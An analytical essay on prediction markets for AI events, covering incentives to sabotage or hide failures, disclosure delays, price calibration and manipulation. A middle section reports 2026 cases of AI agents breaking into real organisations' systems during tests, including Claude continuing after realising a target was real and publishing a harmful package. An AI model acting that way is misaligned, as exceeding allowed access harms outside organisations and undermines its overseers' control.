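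However, a No holder needs to hide the failure only until the contract's deadline, which is much easier than hiding it for good, as a shareholder who keeps his shares must. If the news comes out in October, the manager's shares fall then, and he has gained nothing on them by the delay unless he sold some in the meantime. His No positions, though, already paid out on 30 September.

If the engineer also has $500,000 in company shares, a breach wins her $20,000 on the contracts but loses her $20,000 on the shares, so she has no financial reason to cause it. Paying staff in shares therefore gives some protection against sabotage, but it increases the temptation to keep quiet about a failure.

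### What happens when everyone can push

The calculation so far covers one person acting alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, asked what happens when all the traders can affect the result. At the time, companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Google were using internal markets to forecast, for example, whether a project would finish on time. The traders in their model are members of the company, and each can spend effort making the project more or less likely to succeed.

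Each trader pushes the result towards her own side. After simplification, the condition for how hard she pushes is

*c*′(*m*) = (*π* − *p*) ÷ *A*

Here *m* is the size of her push, *c*′(*m*) is the cost of pushing slightly harder, *π* is the chance she gives the event after allowing for everyone's efforts, *p* is the price, and *A* measures how much she dislikes risk. If she thinks the event is likelier than the price implies, *m* is positive and she tries to make it happen; if she thinks it is less likely, she tries to prevent it.

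The pushes cancel only in part. Suppose two traders dislike risk equally, but the first gives an event a 20% chance and the second gives it 2%. Their odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 49. In this model, the odds implied by the price are the geometric mean of the two, 1 to 14, so the price is 1/15 of a dollar, or about 6.7 cents. The first trader's estimate is 13.3 percentage points above the price, and the second's is 4.7 below it. If the cost of pushing rises with the square of the effort, the first trader pushes nearly three times as hard.

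Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two such traders together raise the chance of the event when the price is below 50 cents and lower it when the price is above. Contracts on AI accidents would normally trade well below 50 cents, so the model, taken literally, implies that opening a market on a rare accident makes the accident a little more likely.

That conclusion assumes that pushing the outcome is equally difficult and risky in both directions, which fits project deadlines better than accidents. An engineer at an AI company risks prison if she causes a breach, but preventing one is part of her job. If the model accounted for this difference, the No holders might well push harder. The model also excludes concealment, since everybody finds out whether the project finished on time. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to later researchers to measure how much manipulation happens in real markets.

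### Paying forecasters without rewarding harm

An organiser who pays forecasters directly can design the payments more freely than an exchange can. *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) identifies which payment rules reward accuracy without giving forecasters a reason to do something the organiser doesn't want.

A bonus based on squared error fails this test, even though an unexpected incident costs the forecaster money. Suppose she earns $1,000 × (1 − the squared error of her forecast). If the chance of an AI incident is 10% and she reports 10%, she can expect

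0.9 × $990 + 0.1 × $190 = $910

But if she can make the incident certain, she can change her forecast to 100% beforehand and collect the full $1,000.

One solution is to add a payment of $1,000 whenever no incident happens. This doesn't depend on her forecast, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. If the chance of an incident is *p* and she reports it honestly, she can now expect

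$1,000 × [1 + (1 − *p*)²]

This is $1,810 when *p* is 10% and falls to $1,000 when the incident is certain. She loses money by raising the risk from any starting value of *p*.

The drawback of a rule that never rewards harm is its cost. Shi and colleagues proved that with *n* forecasters, any such rule can, in the worst case, cost the organiser on the order of *n* times as much as a rule that ignores the problem. In the example, each forecaster who might cause an incident needs her own $1,000, so a panel of 100 would cost an extra $100,000 in a year without an incident. An exchange couldn't fund these payments from traders' stakes, because the losers' stakes go to the winners.

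The extra payment also gives forecasters a reason to hide failures. The organiser pays it if it hasn't learned of an incident, so a forecaster who knows of a secret one earns $1,000 by saying nothing. An AI company that gave its security team a bonus for every year without a breach would have the same problem.

### People who have tried it

On 11 April 2017, bombs exploded beside the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a publicly traded German football club, and injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. The bomber had borrowed money to buy options that would rise in value if the club's shares fell. In November 2018 a court in Dortmund convicted him of 28 counts of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

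Few people would expect to profit from that crime after accounting for the likely punishment. The bomber went ahead anyway, so there are limits to judging the risk by what a sensible person would do. A contract on AI deaths could be a bad bet for thousands of potential saboteurs and still be dangerous if one of them was reckless or sure of getting away with it. Banning event contracts doesn't remove the temptation either, since the bomber used ordinary financial products.

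But trades can give good reason to suspect a crime and still be innocent. In the days before the attacks of 11 September 2001, buying surged in options that would gain if shares in the parent companies of United Airlines and American Airlines fell. Many people concluded that somebody had known about the plot. The 9/11 Commission found in its final report of 2004 that the trades were unconnected to the attacks. One American institution with no ties to al-Qaeda had bought 95% of the United options traded on 6 September, as part of a strategy that included buying shares in American. An options newsletter had recommended much of the trading in American.

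A trader on a prediction market can sometimes change the measurement instead of the event. Polymarket used to settle bets on the daily high temperature in Paris with readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the readings jumped. On 15 April, they rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded anything similar. France's weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about tampering.

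Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported winnings of $14,000 on 6 April and $20,000 on 15 April. They noted that the cause was still unconfirmed, so manipulation is only suspected. Tampering with an automated data system in France carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Even without the prison sentence, a culprit who thought the chance of paying the full fine was much more than one in ten would have expected to lose money on average.

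When an outcome looks almost impossible, a person who can bring it about can make a large profit from a small bet. According to Ta Nea, the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps found that a trader made 180 times his money by buying No shortly before the second jump. At that rate, a profit of $20,000 takes a stake of little more than $110. PAM's limit of a few tens of dollars would not have prevented a large win, since $50 would have returned about $9,000. An exchange should therefore limit the number of contracts a trader can hold instead of the amount she spends.

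Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, was among those who reported the odd readings. He told The Straits Times that he watches the station closely because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the station's data. No outsider like him reads an AI company's internal logs. An employee who altered a record of what an agent had done might have to fool only a few colleagues.

Polymarket switched to a different Paris airport on 19 April. According to Ta Nea, it did not announce the change publicly or reverse the payouts. Critics pointed out that the contracts still depended on a single data provider.

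Traders can also pressure the people who report events, and they don't need special access to do it. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Kalshi's contract on a training pause names The New York Times as its source, so a trader with money on it would have an obvious reason to pressure that newspaper's technology reporters.

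### How long companies took to disclose breaches in 2026

Several AI companies learned in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations. The disclosure gap is the time between a company learning of a failure and the public hearing of it. During this gap, a well-placed person who holds No contracts could do the most to protect their bet.

| Breach | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Disclosure gap |
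|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September | At least 42 days |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | End of July | 18 September | About seven weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Not published | 30 July | Unknown |
| Meta's model enters an outside company's system | Not published | Late July, if not before | August | Probably under six weeks |

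The Medicare case has the best records, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the dates. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing the responsible agency's inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon.

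Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

The other three cases allow a rough comparison because they were all linked to tests by the same contractor, the security firm Irregular. It had unintentionally left internet access on, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant companies in late July (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Anthropic went public on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, and Meta followed in August. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's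 Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* recounts that Google said nothing until The Wall Street Journal contacted it in September.

Google said it saw no need for an announcement because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised the target was real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Claude did not stop when it realised the same thing. In one incident, a harmful software package that Claude had published ran on 15 devices. Google's explanation therefore has some merit, since Anthropic had more to disclose. But companies that had received similar warnings at about the same time still waited very different lengths of time, which suggests that the timing was largely up to them.

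It isn't clear how long Anthropic itself waited, because the date it found its three incidents isn't public. The company found them by checking more than 141,000 test runs, according to The Insider's *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании*. If it first heard about them from Irregular, it waited about a week.

No published account links any of these delays to a bet. Companies have other reasons to wait, including embarrassment, legal advice and the need to check what happened. Officials also cared about timing. On 18 September the Australian agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". By then the agency's security staff, the minister's advisers and Australia's signals intelligence agency knew about the breach. Any of them could have held a No position, and some could have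 argued for a later announcement.

### When settlement depends on a public report

An exchange can't see inside an AI company, so it has to settle a contract on failures using what a newspaper, regulator or company publishes. Suppose a contract had paid out if an OpenAI agent broke into a government system by the end of June and the breach was reported by the end of August. It would have settled No, even though the breach happened on 19 June and OpenAI had known of it for at least 19 days by the end of August.

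Small decisions about paperwork can then be worth a lot of money. An email from the Australian minister's office cites news reports that OpenAI planned to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the count for an incident started on Monday 21 September, the public would hear by 29 September if staff considered it ready, but might not hear until 7 October if they thought it needed a little more work. An employee could defend either answer, and the choice could decide which side won on a contract that ended on 30 September.

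A longer reporting period makes concealment harder. The exchange could require the breach to happen by 30 June but accept reports until the end of the year, so that a No holder would have to keep the breach secret for six months. But this also ties up traders' money for longer. At an interest rate of 4% a year, locking up 95 cents for six months costs 1.9 cents, almost two-fifths of the 5 cents a No buyer could win. Fewer honest people would then buy No, which would push the Yes price above the real chance of a breach.

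### What reporting laws change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. Developers have 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and an accompanying voluntary code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

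These deadlines make the manager's excuse less convincing. If a law required a report within 15 days and he pushed for a review that took 30, his lawyers and colleagues would ask why. Suppose that scrutiny raised his chance of getting caught from 2% to 10%. His expected penalty would rise from $4,000 to $20,000, which is more than the $12,000 he gains from the delay. The laws mostly punish the company rather than the individual, but that gives the company a reason to watch him.

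The laws would have done less in the summer's cases than these deadlines suggest. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. But California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. It probably doesn't cover the Medicare breach, in which there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal records. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is uncertain whether a break-in at an Australian agency that did so little damage would count as one.

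The reports also go to officials, and California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. A company could therefore report an incident as the law requires, and a contract that depended on newspaper reports could still settle No. An exchange could instead offer a contract on the number of incidents in the annual summary. A manager who wanted to hide an incident would then have to break the reporting law, and one missing incident would rarely change the payout.

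### Traders who gain by exposing a failure

Yes holders have the opposite incentive from the manager. Suppose an independent security researcher suspects that an AI agent has broken into a company, and the Yes price is 5 cents. She buys 10,000 contracts for $500, spends two months gathering evidence and publishes it. If the contracts pay out, she makes a profit of $9,500. Investigators who short a company's shares before exposing its fraud work in much the same way.

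The strongest reply to the worry about concealment is probably that the contracts also reward disclosure. By revealing a failure, a Yes holder could win the money that a No holder would win if it stayed secret. The Wall Street Journal brought the Gemini breaches into the open by asking about them, but few newspapers can afford many investigations of that kind, and a market could pay other people to do them.

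However, the manager knows what happened and controls much of the evidence, while the researcher has to find it from outside the company. Employees who could help her owe the company confidentiality and are probably barred from trading. The organisation that suffered the break-in may have useful logs, but the Australian agency apparently learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email, almost three months after it happened.

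A Yes holder may also want to publish too soon. The Australian agency took its portal offline on the evening of 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email arrived. If someone had published the details on 11 September, criminals could have read about the weakness while the portal was still running. A responsible researcher would wait for the repair, but she would lose thousands of dollars by waiting if her contract expired on 12 September. A short deadline therefore tempts her to rush, as well as tempting the manager to delay.

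A contract that pays on a newspaper report also rewards someone who can get a false story published. A Yes position pays the same to a researcher who exposes a breach as to an engineer who causes one, so the exchange can't reward the exposure without also rewarding the breach.

### Comparing the remedies

The earlier numbers give a rough idea of what different rules would achieve. In the table, the engineer and the manager each start with 20,000 contracts.

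| Rule | Engineer's gain from causing a breach | Manager's gain from delaying the news |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Limit of 2,000 contracts per person | $1,000 | $1,200 |
| Ban on staff trading, if they obey it | $0 | $0 |
| Investigators who uncover 75% of breaches themselves | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| *Expected penalty, for comparison* | *$200,000* | *$4,000* |

A position limit weakens both temptations. With a limit of 2,000 contracts, the manager's gain is well below his expected penalty. The limit fails if he can open ten accounts, and it also restricts honest customers, such as a small firm that needs 10,000 contracts to cover its loss from a breach. The exchange could exempt firms that prove such a loss. The limit would also reduce the researcher's reward to at most $1,900, which may not pay for two months of work.

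A ban on staff trading is cheaper and leaves outsiders free to trade. As with insider trading, it is also easier to enforce, because an investigator only has to find the bet. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a later paper by Chakraborty and Das, supports keeping out people who can influence the outcome. It models markets in which traders help decide the outcome, and finds that the market can behave in two different ways, depending on how likely those who decide are to trade.

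The ban would have to cover many people who don't work for the AI company. Irregular knew about the Gemini breaches before Google did, and its staff could have bet on several AI companies. Australian officials knew about the Medicare breach more than a week before the public did. An exchange could bar contractors by name and government staff by job, but it would struggle to identify every adviser who had read a ministerial briefing.

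Independent investigators would help only against concealment. If they uncover three-quarters of breaches without the company's help, the manager's delay matters only in the remaining quarter, and his *d* falls from 0.60 to 0.15. But the investigators would need access to internal logs, which an exchange has no power to demand. They would also know the answer before anyone else, so the trading ban would have to cover them too.

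A ban on trading by staff, contractors and investigators seems the best place to start for contracts on AI break-ins, along with a limit on positions for everyone else and a long reporting period. None of these rules would affect the manager's $500,000 in shares, which would give him a reason to keep a breach quiet even if no exchange offered a contract on it, so the reporting laws matter more than any rule an exchange could write.

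## Are the prices accurate, and can they be pushed to mislead?

Supporters of AI contracts think the forecasts are worth having even though insiders will take money from other traders and a few people may be tempted to hide a failure. That defence fails if the prices are badly wrong or if anyone with enough money can move them.

### Does a 30-cent event happen 30% of the time?

A single contract can't show whether a market is well calibrated. If the October contract on an Anthropic pause settled No, that wouldn't prove a price of 40 cents wrong, because six in ten contracts at that price should settle No in a well-calibrated market.

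With enough contracts, researchers can measure the error. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with what later happened. Leaving aside any general lean towards Yes or No, the method fits one number, *b*, to each group of trades:

odds of the event = (odds implied by the price)ᵇ

Political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50% between two days and a month before closing. In that period *b* was 1.83, and it would be 1 if the prices were right. A price of 30 cents implies odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising 0.43 to the power 1.83 gives the actual odds, 0.21, which is a chance of about 17%. By the same calculation, a contract at 70 cents won about 83% of the time. In the last two days before closing, weather prices were too extreme and sports prices were about right.

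So a reader needs to know a contract's subject before converting its price into a probability. AI isn't one of the subjects Le analysed, and contracts on technology launches fall into a large group labelled "Other".

The nearest measurement comes from *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which calculates what Polymarket traders would have earned by holding each purchase until settlement. In its "Tech" category of 3,656 settled contracts, purchases at under 10 cents lost about 21% on average when each contract counted equally, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. Weighted by money, the loss on the cheap contracts is similar, at 19%, but the margin of error includes zero.

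A 20% loss on a 5-cent contract means that the event happens about 4% of the time instead of the 5% the price implies. That difference should matter more to a gambler than to most policymakers. The result also depends on how the researchers weight the contracts. Across all subjects, cheap contracts lost 6% when each contract had equal weight but gained 4% when each group of related contracts had equal weight, because contracts on questions with long lists of possible answers did worse. A monthly question about the best AI model can list 25 companies, most with no real chance.

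Two studies of Kalshi can both be right about prices near the deadline, though they seem to disagree. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that prices on more than 300,000 contracts became more accurate as closing approached, although cheap contracts still won less often than their prices implied. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that sports prices matched results well in the middle of a contract's life and departed from them sharply near the end. A price of 95 cents late in a match is usually a better guide to the result than a price of 50 cents was earlier, even if the true chance is 90%.

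Nobody appears to have published a calibration study of real-money AI contracts alone. For AI accidents, collecting the data would take years. Suppose an exchange listed 100 separate accident contracts at 2 cents each, and the true chance of each accident was 4%. The prices would imply two accidents on average, half the true figure, yet there would still be a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

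### Accurate prices that give no warning

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *Whether Is Not When* that 74% of the site's settled Yes/No contracts ended in No, so someone who predicted No every time would have scored 74%. On contracts about AI accidents, the same person might score 98% without ever predicting an accident.

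Fan and colleagues looked instead at events that did happen. They identified 208 unscheduled events in international conflicts, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and used an AI agent to search the web for the first report of each. They compared these events with 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks.

| Time before the news | Conflict events priced at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 50 cents or more |
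|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | not given |
| One minute | 78% | not given |

The average covers a wide range. The median price a day before the event was 97 cents for talks and meetings, which people arrange in advance, but 32 cents for military strikes. A break-in by an AI agent is presumably more like a strike than an interest-rate decision, though no one has tested this.

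The 56% figure doesn't show that the prices were miscalibrated. If 100 contracts are priced at 30 cents and 30 of the events happen, the prices are perfectly calibrated, even though none of those 30 events was priced above 50 cents beforehand. Calibrated prices can still be of little use to someone who wants a clear warning before an event.

Prices were particularly weak on timing. Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, and Fan and colleagues used these sets to separate whether traders expected an event from when they expected it. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely, but probably not that soon. The day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 7 cents. Across all the sets of deadlines,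 only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing.

Anthropic's delay, which began in November, may have followed the same pattern. The October contract alone makes the traders look too worried, but they may only have been a month early.

### Pushing prices on Manifold

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest experiment on price manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 markets, many about AI, on the play-money site Manifold. In each, they randomly bought Yes until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No until it fell by five, or left the market alone. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

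Prices change all the time for good reasons, so after a real attempt at manipulation, nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Because this experiment assigned its groups at random, news should have affected them equally on average, and the gap between them measures the effect of the pushes. The gap between the Yes and No groups began at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

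Some markets recovered better than others. The table shows the gap that remained after a week.

| Feature of the market | Gap with more of it | Gap with less or none |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |

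Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the others are in the same direction. The Metaculus result makes sense because a trader who sees 17% on Manifold and 12% on Metaculus has a reason to sell. Without a second forecast, she may assume that the people who pushed the price to 17% know something she doesn't.

These markets were small, with 27 traders each on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. But the effect also appeared outside play money, in a follow-up where the researchers pushed 110 Manifold markets by four points using a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They spent $15.72 on average. The gap shrank faster than in the main experiment but was still visible six days later, when Manifold closed the markets.

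Nobody has tried the experiment on a contract with millions of dollars in trading, so the effect there is less certain. The busier Manifold markets recovered faster, which is encouraging. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a very large market, because other traders need more money to reverse it and are more likely to take an expensive trade seriously. The manipulator would also need far more money to move the price that much.

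### When manipulators make prices better

Hanson has long argued that manipulators can benefit a market. In 2006, he, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory experiment in which some participants had an incentive to push the price in one direction. The other participants expected this and gave the manipulators' orders less weight, so prices stayed as accurate as before, as Dai, Jia and Yu recount in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). In 2009, Hanson and Oprea showed in a theoretical model that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate.

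The reasoning is that manipulators overpay, so others can profit by trading against them. Suppose a Yes contract on an AI pause costs 10 cents, which is about right, and a lobbyist offers to buy 10,000 contracts at 30 cents to make a pause look likely. Anyone who knows that the true chance is 10% can sell to him and expect to make 20 cents per contract, or $2,000 in total, which is enough to pay for several days of research. Without his offer, nobody would have bothered to do that research, so his attempt to manipulate the price attracts traders who correct it.

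This works only if the other traders can recognise him. Suppose they see the price jump to 30 cents and think there is a 25% chance that the buyer is an insider, in which case a pause is 90% likely. Otherwise he is a manipulator, and the chance is still 10%. They should then estimate the chance of a pause as

0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%

The contract now looks fairly priced at 30 cents, so nobody sells and the manipulation succeeds, even though everyone thinks the price has probably been manipulated. Contracts on AI companies are especially vulnerable because insiders seem to trade on them. If the exchange could keep insiders out, other traders would have less reason to follow a sudden purchase. But it would also exclude the engineer who knows that no pause is coming and could confidently correct the price.

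Correction also fails when honest traders are short of money or have reached their position limits, when the deadline is so far away that selling isn't worth the wait, or when nobody outside the company has any information. Rasooly and Rozzi note that laboratory traders are usually undergraduates betting on abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn, and the experimenter makes sure that somebody has the relevant information.

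*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation of traders betting on an election. One trader, a "whale" with far more money than the rest, consistently misjudges the odds, and its bets shift the price for a while. The shift is proportional both to the whale's share of the money in the market and to the size of its misjudgement, and it lasts longer if other traders learn slowly or follow the crowd.

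How quickly traders learn makes a large difference. In each round, every simulated trader receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the truth and combines it with her previous belief. If she gives that belief a weight of 0.3, the average in the basic version, and starts out 20 points wrong, she will on average be 6 points wrong after one round and about 2 after two. With a weight of 0.9, she will still be about 7 points wrong after ten rounds.

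The optimistic half of the result depends on honest signals, which is the main reason to be cautious about applying it to AI contracts. Pollsters survey voters every week, but outsiders get no weekly signal of whether Anthropic's executives are discussing a pause. With weaker signals, a whale's effect on the price of an AI contract could last until the company says something.

A large trade isn't necessarily manipulation. In 2024 Polymarket traced $45 million in bets on Donald Trump to a French national. The bets temporarily raised Trump's odds, and he later won the election. If the trader bet because he believed Trump would win, he was using the market as intended, but nobody could have told his motive from the price.

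### Moving the number a contract settles on

A manipulator can also change the figure that decides who gets paid, as someone may have done by tampering with the Paris weather station. Dai and colleagues found signs of this in a Polymarket contract, launched on 12 February 2026, that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute period than at the start.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each period. The jump was almost four times as large when the bet was close to even. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. A movement caused by real news about Bitcoin wouldn't reverse so quickly, so somebody was probably trading Bitcoin to win the bet.

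The researchers then picked out the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading. When a side had a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the close and late trading pushed against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 fitted the pattern of a manipulator, and they made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

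Dai and colleagues identified those accounts by their profits, so some of the 821 may have been lucky. A change in the rules provides better evidence. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The late surge in trading on Binance largely disappeared. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Lucky accounts would also have earned less the second time, but luck wouldn't explain why the surge largely disappeared.

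Many AI contracts also settle on one public number. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* shows that traders exchanged $29 million on that question in January 2026. The winner was the company whose model had the highest score on Arena's leaderboard when the exchange checked. The rules broke ties alphabetically, so Anthropic would have beaten Google if their scores had been equal. DeFi Rate, a site that compares exchanges, explains that "best" in the December contracts means first on the text leaderboard under one setting, so the best model for programming can still lose.

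Companies can influence such a ranking without breaking any rule. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Arena and could publish the best result. This helps even if all the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten such versions, and chance typically moves each score about 5 points up or down, the highest score will on average be 7.7 points above the versions' true score, which may be enough to win a close race.

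Votes are another weak point. In simulations using past votes, Min and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. This doesn't show that anyone has rigged votes to win a bet, and the publicity of ranking first would give a company a much stronger motive to rig them than a bet would.

The remedy for the Bitcoin contract would help only a little here. If exchanges settled contracts on a model's average position over the month, a burst of votes on the last day would matter less, but choosing a flattering version of the model would still affect its position every day.

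### Why catastrophe contracts are cheap

Even if nobody manipulated the market and its traders were well informed, prices would understate the chance of a catastrophe, because money is worth less after one. The winning traders may have died, the exchange may be unable to pay them, or the shops may be closed.

Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a catastrophe is *p*, and a dollar after it is worth only a fraction *v* of a dollar now. She considers a Yes contract that costs *x* and pays $1. If the catastrophe happens, she gains 1 − *x*, but each dollar of this is worth only *v* to her. If it doesn't, she loses *x*. She breaks even when

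*p* × *v* × (1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *x*

Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in *x* gives

*pv* = *x* × (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

so the most she will pay is

*x* = *pv* ÷ (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.10 and *v* is 0.2, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2 cents. If *v* is zero, she won't pay anything.

| Value of a dollar afterwards | Most she will pay if she thinks the chance is 10% | Most she will pay if she thinks it is 50% |
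|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10.0 cents | 50.0 cents |
| $0.50 | 5.3 cents | 33.3 cents |
| $0.20 | 2.2 cents | 16.7 cents |
| $0.05 | 0.6 cents | 4.8 cents |
| Nothing | 0 cents | 0 cents |

A trader on the other side makes the same calculation and will sell at any price above her own limit. If everyone agreed that the chance was 10% and that money would keep a fifth of its value if the event happened, the contract would trade at 2.2 cents, and newspapers would report a 2% chance.

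A reader can't work out the belief behind a price without knowing *v*. A price of 2 cents fits a belief of 2% if money keeps its value, and a belief of 17% if it keeps a tenth. Other distortions raise the price. Someone who could earn 4% interest elsewhere won't pay more than about 96 cents for a No contract that pays $1 in a year, so gamblers who like long odds can hold the Yes price near 4 cents even if nobody else believes in the danger.

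The discount is smaller for smaller disasters. After an ordinary break-in by an AI agent, money is worth as much as ever, and a firm that the break-in left short of cash might value a dollar at more than a dollar. Share prices already reflect some of these milder fears. Shares in the security company CrowdStrike had more than doubled in six months, which Hindustan Times attributes partly to worries about hacking with AI. But the put options that Cowen recommends to people who expect the worst pay out after the crash, so they too are worth less when *v* is lower.

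One way around this problem is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Caplan gave him $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before then, so he can benefit from the bet even if he is right and money becomes worthless.

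Without counting interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of the world ending is above 50%, since he then expects to repay less than $100. But the bet is also a loan. If the world survives, Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation over 13 years. At an interest rate of 2% above inflation, the break-even chance drops to about 35%. Someone desperate for cash might accept the terms without believing in the danger at all.

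An exchange also couldn't easily offer the same deal to strangers. Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030. An exchange would normally protect Caplan by making Yudkowsky deposit the $200 in advance, but that would leave Yudkowsky with less money to spend before the end of the world instead of more. Prepaid bets therefore suit people who know each other and want to test how serious they are, but they don't produce a market price.

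### How 40% became news

24/7 Wall St. reported Polymarket's 40% chance of an Anthropic pause on 10 October 2026 and told investors to take the number seriously because the people behind it had "real money at risk". It didn't say how much money they had at risk.

On the same day, the site relayed a Kalshi price implying an 85% chance that the US central bank would leave interest rates unchanged. That price may be more reliable than the other, although the two look alike on the page. Fan and colleagues found that prices for events like rate decisions were almost always on the right side a week ahead. An unannounced decision inside one company may be closer to the kind of event for which prices were on the right side about half the time.

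Large news organisations also publish these prices. In January 2026 Dow Jones announced that it would show Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*. An article in a US Army intelligence journal proposed using such odds as early signs of security threats. Fan and colleagues also cite research showing that the press mentions a market more often in the days after a large price move, which suggests that someone could attract press attention by causing such a move.

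The exchange may not give readers a reliable explanation of why a price moved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that Polymarket's AI-generated news timelines misrepresented real stories and cited others that did not exist.

Pushing a price far enough to make headlines might cost little. In May 2026, Orrery (2026) counted only about $5,000 of visible orders on a Polymarket contract about the year-end AI leaderboard. Suppose that traders are offering 10,000 Yes contracts on a pause in AI development at prices from 20 to 40 cents, averaging 30, and that the true chance of a pause is 20%. Buying them all costs $3,000 and lifts the price to 40 cents. The contracts are worth $2,000 on average, so the buyer's expected loss is $1,000. An investor who had bet against $1 million of chip shares would more than recover this if the news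 lowered the share price by more than 0.1%.

There is no sign that anyone did this in October. Polymarket posted the figure on a Saturday, when US stock exchanges were closed, so nobody could have seen an immediate reaction in chip shares.

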